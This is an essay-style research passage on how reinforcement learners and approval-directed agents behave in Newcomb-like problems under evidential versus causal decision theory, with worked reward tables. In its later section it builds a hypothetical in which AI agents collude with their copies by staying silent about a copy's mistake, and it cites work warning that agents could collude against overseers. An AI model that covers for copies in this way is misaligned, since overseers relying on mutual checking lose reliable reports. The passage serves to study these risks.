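Even an overseer who cares only about outcomes may end up rewarding acts. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) models reinforcement learning as an agent that chooses whatever will earn the highest score from an overseer, who takes the place of the reward function. She scores each act by estimating how much utility it achieved, and utility depends only on the state of the world. She can calculate this estimate as EDT does or as CDT does, and the agent can use either rule to maximise its score.

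Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and suppose the overseer sees only the act because someone invests the money out of her sight. If she uses EDT, her scores are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The act causes the score, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent both take one box. If the overseer uses CDT and has credence 0.5 that the opaque box was full, she scores one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 501,000, so both agents take two boxes.

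If she instead sees how much money the agent received, she bases the score on that and learns nothing more from the act. The agent then faces the original problem, with a score in place of dollars, and its own decision rule determines its choice.

| What the overseer sees | Overseer's rule | Agent follows CDT | Agent follows EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | CDT or EDT | Two boxes | One box |
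| Only the act | EDT | One box | One box |
| Only the act | CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes |

Oesterheld proves the general result for overseers who may know more than the agent. The main step is that nobody can expect more evidence to move an estimate in a particular direction. The agent therefore expects the overseer's estimate to equal, on average, the one it would make itself.

When the overseer sees only the act, her scores work like the bonuses that made CDT lead to the same choices as EDT, because the reward for each act already reflects the evidential calculation. Someone who knew only about the money would conclude that the agent follows EDT, but if they also knew about the scores, they could not tell which rule it follows.

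An overseer who believes in CDT has to choose between scoring the agent accurately and encouraging the act she thinks is right. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees that it probably has only $1,000, so the accurate score is 101,000. But accurate scores train the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

Human ratings of a language model's answers resemble the case in which the overseer sees only the act, because there is no money for the rater to see. A rater who thinks one-boxing is correct will reward it, so the model can learn to give that answer whichever decision rule it uses to seek approval.

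Oesterheld advises overseers who want to settle such questions themselves to assign scores before they learn anything new about the world, though this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and follows CDT or EDT. Oesterheld leaves open which theory, if any, describes the reinforcement learning algorithms that developers use.

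### What reinforcement learners do in Newcomb-like environments

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study how agents learn in environments that respond to their policy as well as their acts. The traffic around careful self-driving cars is a practical example. On any given day, driving carefully may prevent accidents. But once other drivers know that these cars always give way, they cut in more often, and the cars' journeys take longer.

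Their learners estimate the value of each act from the rewards that followed it, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5. The predictor knows how often the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the average rewards are:

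One-boxing: 10q

Two-boxing: 10q + 5

All choices together: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

| How often the agent takes one box | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Average over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always taking one box is the best policy, but two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing however often the learner one-boxes. A learner with accurate estimates therefore takes both boxes more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The learner can settle only at always two-boxing, the bottom of the table, where it gets half the reward of the best policy.

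Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If such a learner keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each act it uses is the best one for an agent with that policy. If the learner stops trying some acts, it can also settle on one-boxing, because it never corrects a low estimate of two-boxing. A learner may therefore take one box because it explored too little, without reasoning from the evidence or valuing the act.

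Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent has to choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't adopt that policy, so it keeps switching between the cities.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor knows. If it instead forecasts each individual act with 90% accuracy, one-boxing yields an average reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and two-boxing yields 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. This is an ordinary decision process, so the same kind of learner takes one box. An observer who saw only this version might conclude that the learner follows EDT, and one who saw only the earlier version might conclude that it follows CDT, but in both versions the learner just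 compares average rewards. An EDT agent that knew how often it took one box would make the same choices as the learner in both versions, since in the earlier version a single act would give it no further evidence about the prediction.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested simple learners on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and found that they learned the acts with the highest expected reward. It concludes that what designers reward, and how, matters most for what the agents decide. Work by Bell and colleagues supports this. They note that learners that assign values to whole policies generally converge on the best policy they consider, which in Newcomb's problem would be one-boxing. Here the designers have attached the same monetary reward to policies instead of acts.

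Bell and colleagues study simple algorithms and leave other algorithms to future work, including policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models. These methods can also favour an act that makes the whole policy worse, as when Kimi K2.6 learned to defect against its copies.

### Same training choices, different behaviour later

The explanation of a system's choices matters most when it moves to situations that its training did not cover.

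Suppose two AI agents share a computer. Each can use a block of time and gain T points, or yield it and give the other agent M points. In training, T is 2, M is 10, and the other agent makes the same choice 90% of the time. An EDT agent that wants only points yields, because yielding raises the points it expects from the other agent by (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 10 = 8, which is more than the 2 it gives up. A CDT agent that values yielding at 5 points also yields, because 5 is more than 2. Both therefore get the same rewards in training, and no one could use a record of their choices to tell them apart.

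After training, the agents' situation changes in one of three ways: the stakes triple, the other agent is a different model that matches the first one's choices only 55% of the time, or two copies have to check each other's work. In the third case, an agent that reports the other's mistake gains 2 points and the other loses 10. The table shows how many more or fewer points yielding, or staying silent, earns than the alternative.

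| Situation | T | M | Match | EDT, wants only points | CDT, values yielding at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 10 | 90% | +6, yields | +3, yields |
| Higher stakes | 6 | 30 | 90% | +18, yields | −1, takes the time |
| Different model | 2 | 10 | 55% | −1, takes the time | +3, yields |
| Checking a copy | 2 | 10 | 90% | +6, stays silent | −2, reports the mistake |

The last row is the most serious for safety. MacDermott and colleagues note that several safety proposals rely on AI agents policing one another, and that agents with some decision theories could collude against their human overseers. In this case, the EDT agent keeps quiet about its copy's mistake, although both agents looked equally cooperative in training. The CDT agent reports the mistake because its taste is only for yielding computer time. With a broader taste for helping its copies, it would also stay silent,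 and Broome's principle does not determine which taste to ascribe to it.

Before deploying a system, developers can learn which explanation better predicts its choices by varying the stakes, the partner and the type of act. Testing more cases like those in training would not help.

### Whether there is a fact about the network

One might doubt that there is a fact about whether "EDT with a desire for points" or "CDT with a liking for yielding" is the true description of a trained network. The network is a large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Nobody wrote a decision rule or a utility function into it, and training adjusted the numbers only according to the outputs. On this view, the two descriptions are just different summaries of the same behaviour.

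Coherence theorems do not refute this view. In the discussion of Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that such results show only how we can represent an agent's behaviour, not how the agent should decide. Grilo agrees with this reading of Hammond's theorem. The theorem doesn't distinguish an agent that finds two options equally good from one that can't compare them and picks arbitrarily.

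However, our two summaries make different predictions about cases outside training. The network's weights determine how it would respond in those cases, apart from any randomness in its outputs. If it would stay silent about a copy's mistake, "CDT with a liking for yielding" is a bad description of it, even if no one runs the test. The doubt is therefore serious only for explanations that predict the same choice in every possible case, or for networks that fit no simple explanation.

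When two explanations predict the same choices, the network's calculations may still be evidence for one over the other. MacDermott and colleagues define decision theories by what an agent calculates. EDT conditions on the act, CDT considers an intervention on the act, and FDT considers an intervention on the decision rule behind it. An agent using EDT only needs to know how similar agents fared after each act, while an agent using CDT needs to know how they would fare if an outsider assigned the acts at random, in a way that no predictor could foresee. A network might represent one of these quantities and not the other, and researchers could try altering that representation to see whether the choice changes. They would first have to establish what the representation stands for, as Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example showed.

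There may be no such representation to find. Claude Haiku used an evidential calculation at one level of similarity and a dominance argument at another, and Grok chose against the result of its own calculation. A network that combines several such habits may have no single decision rule, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which one it really follows. We find this view most plausible for answers that a model repeats because it recognises a famous puzzle. It is much less plausible for a system that works out the consequences of unfamiliar plans, because the system must use some probabilities to compare them.
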